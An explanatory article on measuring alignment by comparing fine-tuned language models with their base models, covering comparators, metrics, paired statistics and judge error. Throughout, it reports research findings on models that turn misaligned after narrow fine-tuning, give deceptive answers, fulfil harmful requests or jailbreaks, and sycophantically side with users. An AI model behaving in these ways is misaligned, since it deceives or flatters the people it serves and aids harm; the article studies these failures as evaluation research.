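# Judging a fine-tuned language model's alignment by comparison with its own base model

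## What is being compared with what?

Comparison with the base model is one way to evaluate alignment training, in which developers try to get a language model to behave as they and its users want. An evaluator gives the same test to the finished assistant and the pretrained model developers made it from, then reports how much the assistant improved. The test might count false statements, toxic remarks or offers to help with a crime. The result is a difference between the two models' scores, so it depends on the starting model as much as on the finished one, and published studies use quite different starting models.

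The design goes back to the first papers on training assistants. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared Anthropic's pretrained models with the same models under a prompt that set up a helpful conversation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, with GPT-3, the pretrained model it was fine-tuned from.

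### From base model to assistant

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first pretrain the model, training it to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces the base model. Many developers finish pretraining with midtraining, a late stage that uses selected data. For example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained the models in *Alignment Pretraining* on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens of longer or better documents, including one billion tokens of multiple-choice questions with answers. A midtrained model still counts as a base model because developers have not yet trained it to act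 as an assistant.

A base model continues documents, and an instruction is just the beginning of one. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, write that the model tends to repeat the question, make up further questions, add background, or answer in a form people find unhelpful.

Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. Ouyang and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning, in which GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learned to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then trained the assistant to give answers that the reward model scored highly. For the preference step, many later pipelines use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of better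 and worse answers, without a reward model.

An evaluator can give both models the same test because post-training changes a model's weights but not its architecture. InstructGPT, for example, has the same architecture as GPT-3. Both accept any string of text and return probabilities, so an evaluator can sample answers from each or compare the probabilities that each assigns to a good and a bad answer. The two models are also more similar than their behavior suggests. Lin and colleagues took answers written by Llama-2-chat, an assistant from Meta, and checked what the Llama-2 base model would have predicted at each token. The assistant's token was the base model's most probable one at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The differences were mostly in words that convey style or caution, such as "However" and "Thank".

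A multiple-choice format makes it even easier to give a base model and its fine-tuned version the same test. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions, one of them misaligned, and tested their models on them before and after post-training. Practice questions in midtraining had already made the format familiar. In a base model, the test measures how the model predicts an "AI assistant" will behave. Whether this is the same as measuring an assistant's own behavior is open to dispute.

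### Four comparators

The comparator is the model against which an evaluator measures the fine-tuned one. Ouyang and colleagues used three comparators for the largest InstructGPT. Their labellers preferred it to raw GPT-3 on 85% (± 3) of prompts and to GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt on 71% (± 4), a 14-point difference that comes entirely from the choice of comparator. Their main chart compares every model with a GPT-3 that had only supervised fine-tuning.

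When an assistant is compared with its raw base model, the difference includes everything that post-training did, even teaching the model to answer questions. This can make the comparison unfairly favorable to the assistant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that prompts written for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got much the same result. Askell and colleagues left completely unprompted models out of their human comparisons, reasoning that these models would rarely keep to a dialogue format.

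Another possible comparator is a base model with an assistant prompt. One such prompt consists of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. This comparison measures what training adds beyond the prompt, so the result depends on how good the prompt is.

A third choice is the starting checkpoint, the saved copy of the model just before the training under evaluation. Comparing the trained model with this checkpoint shows what one stage of training did. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of how post-training affects cooperation between language models, lists 21 checkpoints in seven families, with one base, one supervised and one preference-trained model in each, and gives the training objective for each preference-trained model. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that post-training, on average, made models' answers worse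 at telling human-written German texts from AI-written ones. In the two models with a published checkpoint for every stage, the change came during supervised fine-tuning. Comparing only the base and finished models would have shown the decline but not which stage caused it. However, the base model in a study is not always the exact checkpoint from which the next stage started. According to *Coopshift*, the documentation for the supervised SmolLM2 model lists a parent with a longer context window than the standard published base model used in the study.

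Companies also often compare a new model with their own previous release. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports changes in tone and instruction following as percentages relative to Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison helps customers decide whether to switch, but it provides little information about alignment training, because two releases can differ in pretraining data, size and much else. Readers also cannot add up the gains across successive cards to get a comparison with a pretrained model, because Google warns that it computed these results with improved evaluations and that they are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

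### When "base" means a chat model

The textbook definition of a "base" model is a raw pretrained model, but much of the recent literature uses the word for whatever model the researchers started with, which is often an assistant. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as insecure computer code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Its abstract describes a benchmark, EMERGE, that tracks eight misaligned behaviours "from base to fine-tuned models". The section on scoring, however, gives the comparator as the model's "instruction-tuned starting point", so every "base" in the study had already been through post-training.

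Comparison with a raw base model measures how much good alignment training did, whereas comparison with an aligned chat model measures how much of that good survives further training. In the second case, the best result one can normally hope for is no change. Qwen3.8-27B came out best in EMERGE because its misalignment rate, the share of test items on which a model gives the answer defined as misaligned, barely changed, from 13.5% to 13.7%. (EMERGE suggests that its light form of fine-tuning may have had little effect on this model's unusual architecture.) These figures don't show whether the original post-training of Qwen3.8-27B achieved anything, because the experiment didn't include the raw base model. A study of how assistants go wrong doesn't need to include it, so the aligned chat model is the right comparator, although calling it a base model is misleading.

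Papers often use "base model" for a model that has already been aligned. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, define their base reference model as "the initial pre-trained model prior to alignment", but then use two assistants, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They measure alignment as the share of held-out answer pairs in which the model gives the human-preferred answer the higher probability. On helpfulness, their method raised this share from 61.64% to 66.25% for the Llama model. The gain of 4.61 points came from further preference training of a model that Meta had already aligned. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, likewise compare 213 fine-tuned models with "base models" that are in fact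 the chat models Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B-it. They also use the term "source model", which is better because it implies nothing about earlier training.

### Stating the result

Suppose a test has 1,000 items. The base model gives a misaligned answer on 200 of them and the fine-tuned model on 120, so the misalignment rates are 20% and 12%. There are several ways to turn the two rates into one number.

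| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over base | 20% − 12% | 8 percentage points |
| Relative reduction | 8 ÷ 20 | 40% |
| Odds ratio | (12 ÷ 88) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) | about 0.55 |
| Headroom-normalised shift | (12 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) | −0.10 |

The gain over base is the easiest to interpret, since a gain of 8 points means eight fewer failures per hundred items. But a fall from 9% to 1% and a fall from 98% to 90% are both gains of 8 points, and they describe very different models. The size of a change also depends on how much room there was for it. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), fine-tuning raised misalignment rates on questions of gender equality from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. On physical safety, it raised the Llama models' rates by at most 6.3 points, but those rates were already high. The point differences alone don't show whether the Llama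 models were more resistant to the training or their rates had less room to rise.

Relative reduction is the net share of the base model's failures that disappeared. It needs care when the starting rate is tiny, because a fall from 1% to 0.6% is also a 40% reduction. The relative change also depends on whether one counts failures or acceptable answers. In the example, failures fell by 40%, but acceptable answers rose by only 10%, from 80% to 88%, and an author can report either figure.

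The odds of failure are the number of failures per success, here 0.25 for the base model and about 0.136 for the fine-tuned one. The odds ratio is the second divided by the first, or 0.55. It is convenient because counting acceptable answers instead of failures simply gives the reciprocal, 1.83. But people read 0.55 as a 45% cut in failures, when the cut was 40%. The error grows when failures are common. A fall from 90% to 54% is also a 40% reduction, but its odds ratio is 0.13.

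Domingues and colleagues use the last measure in the table. They divide the change in the rate by the headroom, the distance between the starting rate and 100%:

Δ = (r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r)

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. Zero means no change, 1 means the worst possible rate, and a negative value means improvement. The measure suits the study of damage, where the starting rate limits how much worse a model can get. A shift of 0.425 from a start of 60%, for example, amounts to 17 points. For improvement, the room available is the failure rate itself, so relative reduction is the natural counterpart.

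A reader also needs the results for each item, because the four numbers don't show which items changed. If the 120 failures after training were all among the original 200, training repaired 80 items and broke none. If the two sets of failures don't overlap, it repaired 200 and broke 120.

The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, human or machine, prefers one model's answer to the comparator's. If a judge cared only about misaligned answers and split ties evenly, the fine-tuned model in the example would win 54% of the time, however the failures overlapped. Real judges also respond to tone, completeness and layout, so a win rate can be much higher than the change in failures alone would produce. InstructGPT invented facts on 21% of tasks that called for sticking to a given text, against 41% for GPT-3. A judge who cared only about invented facts would have preferred InstructGPT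 about 60% of the time, but the labellers, who judged whole answers on a wider range of prompts, preferred it 85% of the time. Some papers convert win rates into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, in which a lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%. Neither measure shows how often each model fails. A judge who cared only about misaligned answers would also give a win rate of 54% if the base model failed on 68% of prompts and the fine-tuned model on 60%. The quality of the judge is also a concern, particularly when the comparator is weak.

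### The fixed standard

A fixed standard is a level of behaviour that someone sets without reference to the base model, such as a maximum failure rate. Judging the example by a fixed standard means asking only whether 12% is acceptable and ignoring the 20%.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, combines the two approaches in a grading scale it introduced in *AILuminate* (2025) and kept in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). The grade "Excellent" has a fixed standard: at most 0.1% of a system's responses may break the benchmark's safety rules. Every other grade depends on the ratio of the system's failure rate to that of a reference system: up to 0.5 is "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 is "Fair", and 3 or more is "Poor". A model that fails on 12% of items exceeds the limit for "Excellent" by a factor of 120, so its grade depends on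 the reference. Compared with the example's base model, which fails on 20%, its ratio would be 0.6 and its grade "Good", but compared with a reference that fails on 4%, its ratio would be 3 and its grade "Poor". MLCommons guards against an easy reference by using the second-best system it has access to, which is much harder to match than a raw base model.

With a fixed standard, somebody has to justify the number. *AILuminate* calls 0.1% the "current ideal", which is more an aspiration than an argument based on the harm one bad response in a thousand would do. A comparison needs no such justification, which is probably part of its appeal.

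Domingues and colleagues object that ordinary safety benchmarks measure safety "as an absolute property" and so mix the effects of fine-tuning with behavior the model already had. The objection is sound for their purpose, but measuring only the change leaves out how safe the model was to begin with. Fine-tuning shifted Qwen3.8-27B's rate of deceptive answers by only 0.005, yet the starting rates for deception across the study's models ranged from 46% to 70%. An evaluator with a limit of 10% would have rejected the model both before and after fine-tuning.

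## What does the comparison show that a single score cannot?

A misalignment rate of 12% measures how a model behaves on a test but doesn't show why. Its developers may have trained it well, its pretraining text may have contained little harmful material, or the test may have been easy. If the base model fails on 20% of the same items, the 8-point difference must come from the training done after pretraining, because both models had the same pretraining and were given the same test. The comparison can also show that training made a model worse, which the finished model's score alone can't.

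### Crediting the difference to the training

Model weights, unlike a patient's health, don't change on their own, so if an evaluator has the right starting checkpoint and tests both models in the same way, any difference beyond chance comes from the training run. A model from a different pretraining run would be a worse baseline, even if it was trained on the same data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that two safety-trained copies of one pretrained model failed on nearly the same jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request), with a correlation of 0.984, whereas models from separate pretraining runs on the same data correlated at only 0.811.

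To be tested in the same way, both models must get the same items in the same words, with the same system prompt and any worked examples. The evaluator must use the same temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is), draw the same number of answers per item and cut them off at the same length. One judge must grade all the answers with the same instructions and threshold, preferably without knowing which model wrote each answer. The fine-tuning data must not contain the test items, or part of the gain may be memorisation. Identical prompts can still put a raw base model at a disadvantage, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged for GPT-3.

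Even a perfectly fair comparison with the starting model measures the combined effect of the whole training run. The difference could come from the training examples' topics, tone, length or random order, or from a number of technical settings. To separate these causes, researchers need another training run that differs in only one respect. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* compares fine-tuned models with the four instruction-tuned models they started from, and also includes one such pair of runs. The researchers picked 391 examples from Dolly, a public dataset of instructions and answers, whose answers select one option from several. One example asks which vehicles to avoid if you don't want to risk a flat tyre. The matching test question asks which job applicants to avoid if you don't want to risk hiring an unreliable employee, and lists groups such as older,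 disabled and immigrant applicants. Fine-tuning on the selected examples raised misalignment rates on such questions more than fine-tuning on 391 random Dolly examples did. A comparison with the starting models alone would have shown the rise, but not that this kind of example was partly responsible for it.

### Comparing item by item

Because both models answer the same items, the evaluator can compare them one item at a time. Suppose a test of 500 items gives these results:

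| | Fine-tuned model fails | Fine-tuned model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model fails | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Base model passes | 10 | 390 | 400 |
| Total | 60 | 440 | 500 |

The misalignment rates are again 20% and 12%, a gain of 8 points. The standard error of that gain is the typical size of the error that comes from having drawn these 500 items rather than others like them. To calculate it, score each item +1 if only the base model fails, −1 if only the fine-tuned model fails, and 0 if the two agree. The average score is (50 − 10) ÷ 500 = 0.08, which is the gain, and its standard error is

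SE (paired) = √{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n}

where b is the number of items that only the base model fails, c the number that only the fine-tuned model fails, and n the number of items. This comes to √[(0.12 − 0.0064)/500] = 0.015, or 1.5 points. If the evaluator had tested the models on two separate sets of 500 items, the formula would be

SE (separate) = √{[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / n}

where p and q are the two misalignment rates. This comes to √[(0.16 + 0.1056)/500] = 0.023, or 2.3 points.

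Pairing helps because the two models tend to fail the same items. A test that happens to contain many hard items raises both failure rates, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the general rule that pairing reduces the variance of the difference (the square of its standard error) by twice the covariance of the two models' scores, divided by n. In the example, the scores correlate at about 0.58, and the evaluator would need a separate set of about 1,170 items for each model to match the precision of 500 shared items. The 50 items that both models fail add nothing to the measured difference between them, however serious those failures are.

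The extra precision from pairing hardly matters for a gain of 8 points, since the 95% confidence interval is well above zero either way, at 5 to 11 points with pairing and 3.5 to 12.5 without. It matters more for small gains. If the base model alone had failed on 30 items instead of 50, the gain would be 4 points, with an interval of 1.5 to 6.5 with pairing and −0.3 to 8.3 without, so only the paired interval would exclude zero. A reader who has only the two published rates can calculate only the wider interval, which is a good reason to follow Miller's advice and also publish the paired standard error and the correlation.

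McNemar's test, one of the paired tests in the software library *evalci* (2026), checks whether the gain could be due to chance. It uses only the 60 items on which the models differ. If training had made no difference, each of these items would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 10 would occur less than once in a million tests.

These calculations assume that the items are independent. Many alignment tests contain several rewordings of the same request, and a model that fails on one will probably fail on the others. Miller shows how to correct for such clusters. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the uncorrected one.

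The calculations also treat each verdict as fixed, although a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four instruction-tuned models, but no base models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The judge's verdict changed at least once on 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, the verdict on a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling only 90.3% of the time. Some of the 60 items in the example might therefore have received different verdicts if the evaluator had run the test again.

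The remedy is to draw several answers per item from each model and average them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the benefit on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the models' results problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the benefit for alignment tests could be larger or smaller.

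Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as an easier remedy, even though the model then gives its most probable answer nearly every time. On a question with two options, a model that picks the harmful one 40% of the time at normal temperature never picks it at zero, so the evaluator is no longer measuring how often the model picks it at normal temperature. The change may differ in size between the base model and the fine-tuned one, in which case it distorts the gain as well as the two rates.

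### Which errors of measurement cancel?

An LLM judge makes mistakes, and in a single score they go straight into the result. In a comparison they can partly cancel. Suppose a judge flags a share s of the misaligned answers and, wrongly, a share f of the acceptable ones. A model with a true misalignment rate of p then gets a measured rate of

s·p + f·(1 − p)

and if s and f are the same for both models, the measured gain is (s − f) times the true gain. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the two models in the example would come out at 26% and 19.6% instead of 20% and 12%. The measured gain would be 6.4 points instead of 8, which is too small but in the right direction. An evaluator with a fixed limit of 15% would be worse off, because this judge's errors would lead to the rejection of a model that actually meets the limit.

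Changing a judge's threshold has a similar effect, since a stricter definition of misalignment lowers both s and f. In the study of context confusion, a judge scored each answer's misalignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores of 70 or more as misaligned. They repeated the main evaluation with thresholds from 50 to 90. The misalignment rates changed, but the before-and-after pattern stayed the same for all four models and all three subjects (gender equality, privacy and physical safety). This was a favorable case because many of the increases were large, including two above 40 points. A change of one or two points might disappear at a different threshold.

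The errors don't cancel when the judge treats the two models' answers differently. This is a real risk because training changes tone, length and layout, and a judge may react to all of them. Suppose both models truly fail on 12% of items, but the judge wrongly flags 10% of the base model's acceptable answers because they ramble, and only 2% of the assistant's because its answers are more polite. With s still at 0.9, the measured failure rates are 19.6% and 12.6%, so the assistant appears 7 points better when the two models are equal. Adding test items makes the measured rates more precise but doesn't remove this bias. People have to grade a sample of answers from each model so that the evaluator can estimate s and f separately for each.

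Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found an error in the opposite direction. They fine-tuned the chat versions of four Llama and Qwen models on harmless tasks, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice science, and compared the results with the original chat models. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked many incoherent single-letter replies as unsafe, so a loss of ability looked like a loss of safety. The direction of change sometimes depended on the judge. When they trained the smallest Llama model on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, Llama Guard often marked fewer answers as harmful with each pass through the data, while a judge that counted compliance with unsafe requests recorded more compliance. Both results could be correct, since a model can comply with an unsafe request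 in a harmless way.

The result also depends on the test items. After training on school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave fewer harmful answers than its starting checkpoint on SORRY-Bench but more on a set of BeaverTails requests. Comparing a model with its base can't resolve this disagreement, because each result may be correct for its own kind of request. Authors who write that a model became safer should therefore name the test and the judge.

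### Finding the damage that training does

A developer who looks only at general safety scores can miss serious damage. In the study of context confusion, researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction-tuned model, on about 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data was the right thing to do, such as preserving recordings from a wildlife survey. Its misalignment rate on questions about people's private data rose from 2.4% to 31.2%. On three general alignment tests, the rate rose by less than one percentage point, so the before-and-after comparison exposed the damage only because the researchers knew to test questions about private data.

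In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examine how much such findings depend on chance. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on versions of Dolly and Alpaca without safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. A control experiment brought the total to 150 checkpoints. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench and measured the share that each model fulfilled.

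Fine-tuning raised this share substantially above the starting model's in every combination, but the size of the increase varied. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled from 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. That 9-point spread is larger than the gain in the 500-item example. The standard error of 1.5 points doesn't cover this variation, because it describes how the result might change with other test items, not with another training run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of capabilities rather than alignment, draws the same distinction and compares retraining with a new seed to measuring an object twice to learn how precise a ruler is.

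A single training run can show that one model got worse, but a claim about the training method needs several runs, especially if the effect is small. Averaged over the seeds, Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with only one training run might have reached the opposite conclusion. Fraser and colleagues also ran the whole test five times on the same model. The results generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the starting ones, so the same number of answers can give a less precise score for a fine-tuned model than for its starting model.

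The control experiment tested whether the damage came from the content of the training data or from the process of fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in both datasets and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. It fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests than it did after training on the datasets' answers. With the Dolly questions, it was slightly safer than before after one pass through the data, but slightly less safe by the end. Changing the weights therefore doesn't cause most of the damage by itself, and the new content or format of the datasets' answers is the more likely cause.

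It is unclear which kind of model Fraser and colleagues started from, and this affects what "damage" means here. They describe their starting models as instruction-tuned, but Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 are the names of raw base models, and the corresponding assistants have "Instruct" in their names. If the starting models were raw, part of the increase in harmfulness may only show that they learned to answer requests, including harmful ones. The control experiment doesn't rule this out, because training a base model on its own answers would teach it little about answering requests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who certainly started from assistants, got more mixed results. On average, only the smallest Llama model became more harmful, and a Qwen model's harmfulness rate fell from a high 27.0% to 8.5% after training on school mathematics. There is good evidence that harmless fine-tuning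 can damage safety, but it doesn't show that such training always does.

An evaluator who doesn't know everything the training involved may be unable to tell what caused a change in a model's behavior. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, an aligned chat model from OpenAI, on the same datasets through OpenAI's online service, and it fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than before. The service's log recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added safety measures during training or afterwards, so they couldn't attribute the change to the data. The lower rate also doesn't show that some of the answers the model did give were abusive in a way the researchers hadn't seen from the starting model.

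Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, challenge the interpretation of before-and-after findings on emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an aligned chat model, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Throughout, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had an LLM judge grade the answers. The risky advice made the model misaligned on these unrelated questions, as in earlier studies. About 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect, as if the model had become immune.

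Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again, and they concluded that most of the apparent rapid realignment was also due to length. The attribution argument held, because the training runs did cause the measured differences, but it was a mistake to assume that the safety of the advice explained the whole effect. The experiment does not show whether the longer examples changed the model's advice or only how the judge graded it.

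Two models with the same score can respond quite differently to further training. To avoid the influence of earlier alignment, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, used raw base models such as Llama-3.1-8B and gave them basic instruction training before the experiments. They too found that a few steps of training on benign answers removed most emergent misalignment, though that result now needs to be checked for differences in answer length. In another experiment, they trained models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones until their safety scores were back near the baseline. A before-and-after comparison would have shown almost no change. But when they trained the models on safe answers again, those with more safety training in the first stage learned faster. Likewise, models that had recovered from emergent misalignment became misaligned again more quickly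 if their first exposure had been longer.

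## Can a base model be given an alignment test?

Researchers who fine-tune a chat model further can run the same safety test on it before and after, because it is an assistant both times. A base model hasn't been trained as an assistant. Researchers can still run the test on it and compute a misalignment rate, but it is less clear what that rate measures.

### What the score measures

A base model's training text includes crime novels and court transcripts as well as helpful answers. If an evaluator gives it a document in which a user asks an AI assistant how to break into a house, it predicts a continuation, which might be a refusal, a set of instructions or another question from the user. The base model's misalignment rate is the share of test items on which it predicts that the character in the prompt will behave badly. That rate would probably be higher if the prompt described a burglar's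 accomplice instead of an AI assistant, although the weights would be the same. The fine-tuned model also predicts tokens, but post-training has made one character the default, so its behavior usually depends less on how the prompt describes the character.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object to testing base models in this way, though they write about reasoning, not alignment. They argue that a test should measure something the model was trained to do. They give the example of a classifier trained only to tell benign tumors from malignant ones. It may also be able to guess a patient's gender, and do so less accurately for older patients, but this wouldn't show that a classifier trained to predict gender would have the same weakness. Pretraining aims at predicting likely text, so when a base model reaches a correct conclusion, the correctness is a by-product.

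Graders can misread a base model's answers. A base model may continue a multiple-choice question with "C" because it is imitating a textbook that goes on to explain why C is a common mistake. A grader who reads only the letter records a reasoning error. The grader can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or wasn't answering the question, a problem Chan and colleagues call the instruction-following confound.

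A base model can give right answers by accident too. Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and another 7,600 in which the second sentence repeated the other half of the first, as in "Sam made dinner." Most of the models usually completed both kinds of prompt with the half that the second sentence had left out, which is a valid inference in the first kind and a fallacy in the second. The experiment included no assistants, so it doesn't show that post-training removes this tendency.

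Chan and colleagues consider several objections. One is that developers choose good pretraining data, such as textbooks, so base models may learn to be correct. They answer that good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers as warnings. They also accept that the line between base models and assistants is blurred, since pretraining data often include instructions with correct answers. But they reply that developers select only good answers for post-training, whereas they don't deliberately remove faulty reasoning from pretraining data. Another objection is that certain techniques can get a base model to follow instructions. Chan and colleagues see these techniques as ways to control for the confound, and say researchers must show that the control is sufficient. Finally, they grant that a base model's score is a convenient forecast of its score after post-training, though it can't show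 how much of the later improvement comes from better reasoning and how much from better instruction following.

The argument is in one way stronger for alignment than for reasoning. A wrong sum is wrong in any document, but a threat can be an accurate prediction of what a villain would say, so a base model can fail an alignment item by predicting well. When Tice and colleagues' base models chose the misaligned of two actions for an "AI assistant", they may have been predicting how AI characters tend to behave in stories.

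The argument is weaker in another way. Reasoning tests measure ability, and a failure is evidence of inability only if the model was attempting the task. Alignment tests mostly measure tendencies. If a model writes burglary instructions under a certain prompt, it has a tendency to do so under that prompt, and a burglar could use the instructions whatever the model was attempting. The score is therefore a real measurement of the model and the prompt together. It is fair to write that post-training cut the misalignment rate from 20% to 12% under a given prompt, but misleading to write that the base model "is 20% misaligned", as if that were a fixed property like its number of parameters.

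### Base models that refuse

Base models refuse some harmful requests, although many researchers assumed that models learn to do so only during fine-tuning. In 2024, three researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and to a chat model made from each. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average and the chat models 90%. Post-training therefore accounted for 42 percentage points, rather than the 90 that one would credit to it by assuming that base models never refuse. In *SafeEvo* (2026), the pretrained-only models refused between 15% and 48% of harmful requests.

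The researchers then tested Pythia 12B, an older open model pretrained on a public dataset. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the request as the user's and left space for the assistant's reply. They then added the introduction used with Vicuna, a chat model made from LLaMA 1, which describes a curious user and an assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. Pythia refused 100% of the requests with this prompt, although the introduction doesn't mention safety. If a chat model fine-tuned from Pythia refused 90%, fine-tuning would appear to have raised the refusal rate by 77 points if the base model was given the short prompt, but lowered it by 10 points if it was given the longer one.

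A refusal rate of 100% can also overstate a base model's alignment. The researchers classed many refusals by Pythia and LLaMA 1 as incompetent, meaning that the model declined because it didn't understand the request or didn't know how to fulfil it. Phrase matching counts "I'm sorry, I don't understand" as a refusal and can miss a principled refusal that opens in an unusual way. A model that doesn't understand a question about burglary may not understand one about baking either, so an evaluator also needs harmless requests and a grader who records the reason for each refusal. Without these, the evaluator would see no change when post-training replaces confused refusals with principled ones.

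### Do base models agree with the user?

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's stated view, right or wrong. Perez and colleagues tested for it in 2022 with questions on politics, philosophy and research on language processing. In each item, a user gives a short biography that includes an opinion, then asks a question with two possible answers, one of which matches that opinion. A model that ignored the opinion would match it about half the time. Anthropic's largest models matched it on more than 90% of the philosophy and research questions, and the rate was similar with many steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and with none.

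That result was surprising for a pure text predictor, since the prompt gives little reason to predict so confidently that the assistant will agree. In 2023 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran the research questions on OpenAI's base models. Davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, and the newer davinci-002 agreed 53.5% of the time. In an earlier, rougher run, two of OpenAI's fine-tuned models had agreed 93% and 95% of the time. Readers pointed to a difference in scoring and to a phrase missing from the end of the prompt. Neither closed the gap, and restoring the phrase raised davinci's rate only to 56.7%.

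Another reader suggested that Anthropic's model with zero steps of RLHF wasn't a pure base model. In related work, Anthropic had begun RLHF from a model fine-tuned to behave as if it always had the prompt of 14 polite conversations. Starting from such a model would make the agreement much less surprising. But Perez had already said the study used no such step, so the conflict remained unexplained.

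Newer studies use models whose developers have published a checkpoint for each stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gave the same items to SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Among answers that took a clear side, the base models sided with the user 71–72% of the time and the final assistants 92–94%. The base models' rates fall between the two earlier results, and post-training made all three families more sycophantic.

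Other tests in the same study gave different results. When Yang and colleagues challenged models' correct answers to mathematical or medical questions, the base models switched to a wrong answer 59–78% of the time and the assistants 43–68%, so post-training appeared to help. It appeared to do harm on requests for personal advice, where the base models averaged 41–53% on measures such as validating the user's feelings and avoiding direct guidance, and the assistants averaged 74–87%.

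Both comparisons have problems. In the challenge test, the base models had to complete a plain transcript that ended with the label "Revised Answer", which may suggest that the answer should change. The assistants got the challenge as an ordinary chat message. In the advice test, the base models' averages include only the answers that a judge found both coherent and relevant to the user's situation, which were 15–48% of their answers. Excluding the rest is reasonable, but it makes a large difference. OLMo 3's base model validated the user's feelings in 26% of all its answers to open-ended requests for advice and in 47% of the coherent ones.

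In another test, Yang and colleagues gave models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and asked for one-word verdicts. The community had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly. SmolLM3's base model sided with the poster on 0.2% of the posts and OLMo 3's on 99.7%. These scores mean almost nothing, because each base model gave nearly the same verdict whatever the post said. The final assistants sided with the poster on 65.6% and 90.2%. Compared with their base models, SmolLM3 would appear to get 65 points worse and OLMo 3 almost 10 points better, but both figures would depend mainly on which verdict the base model happened to give.

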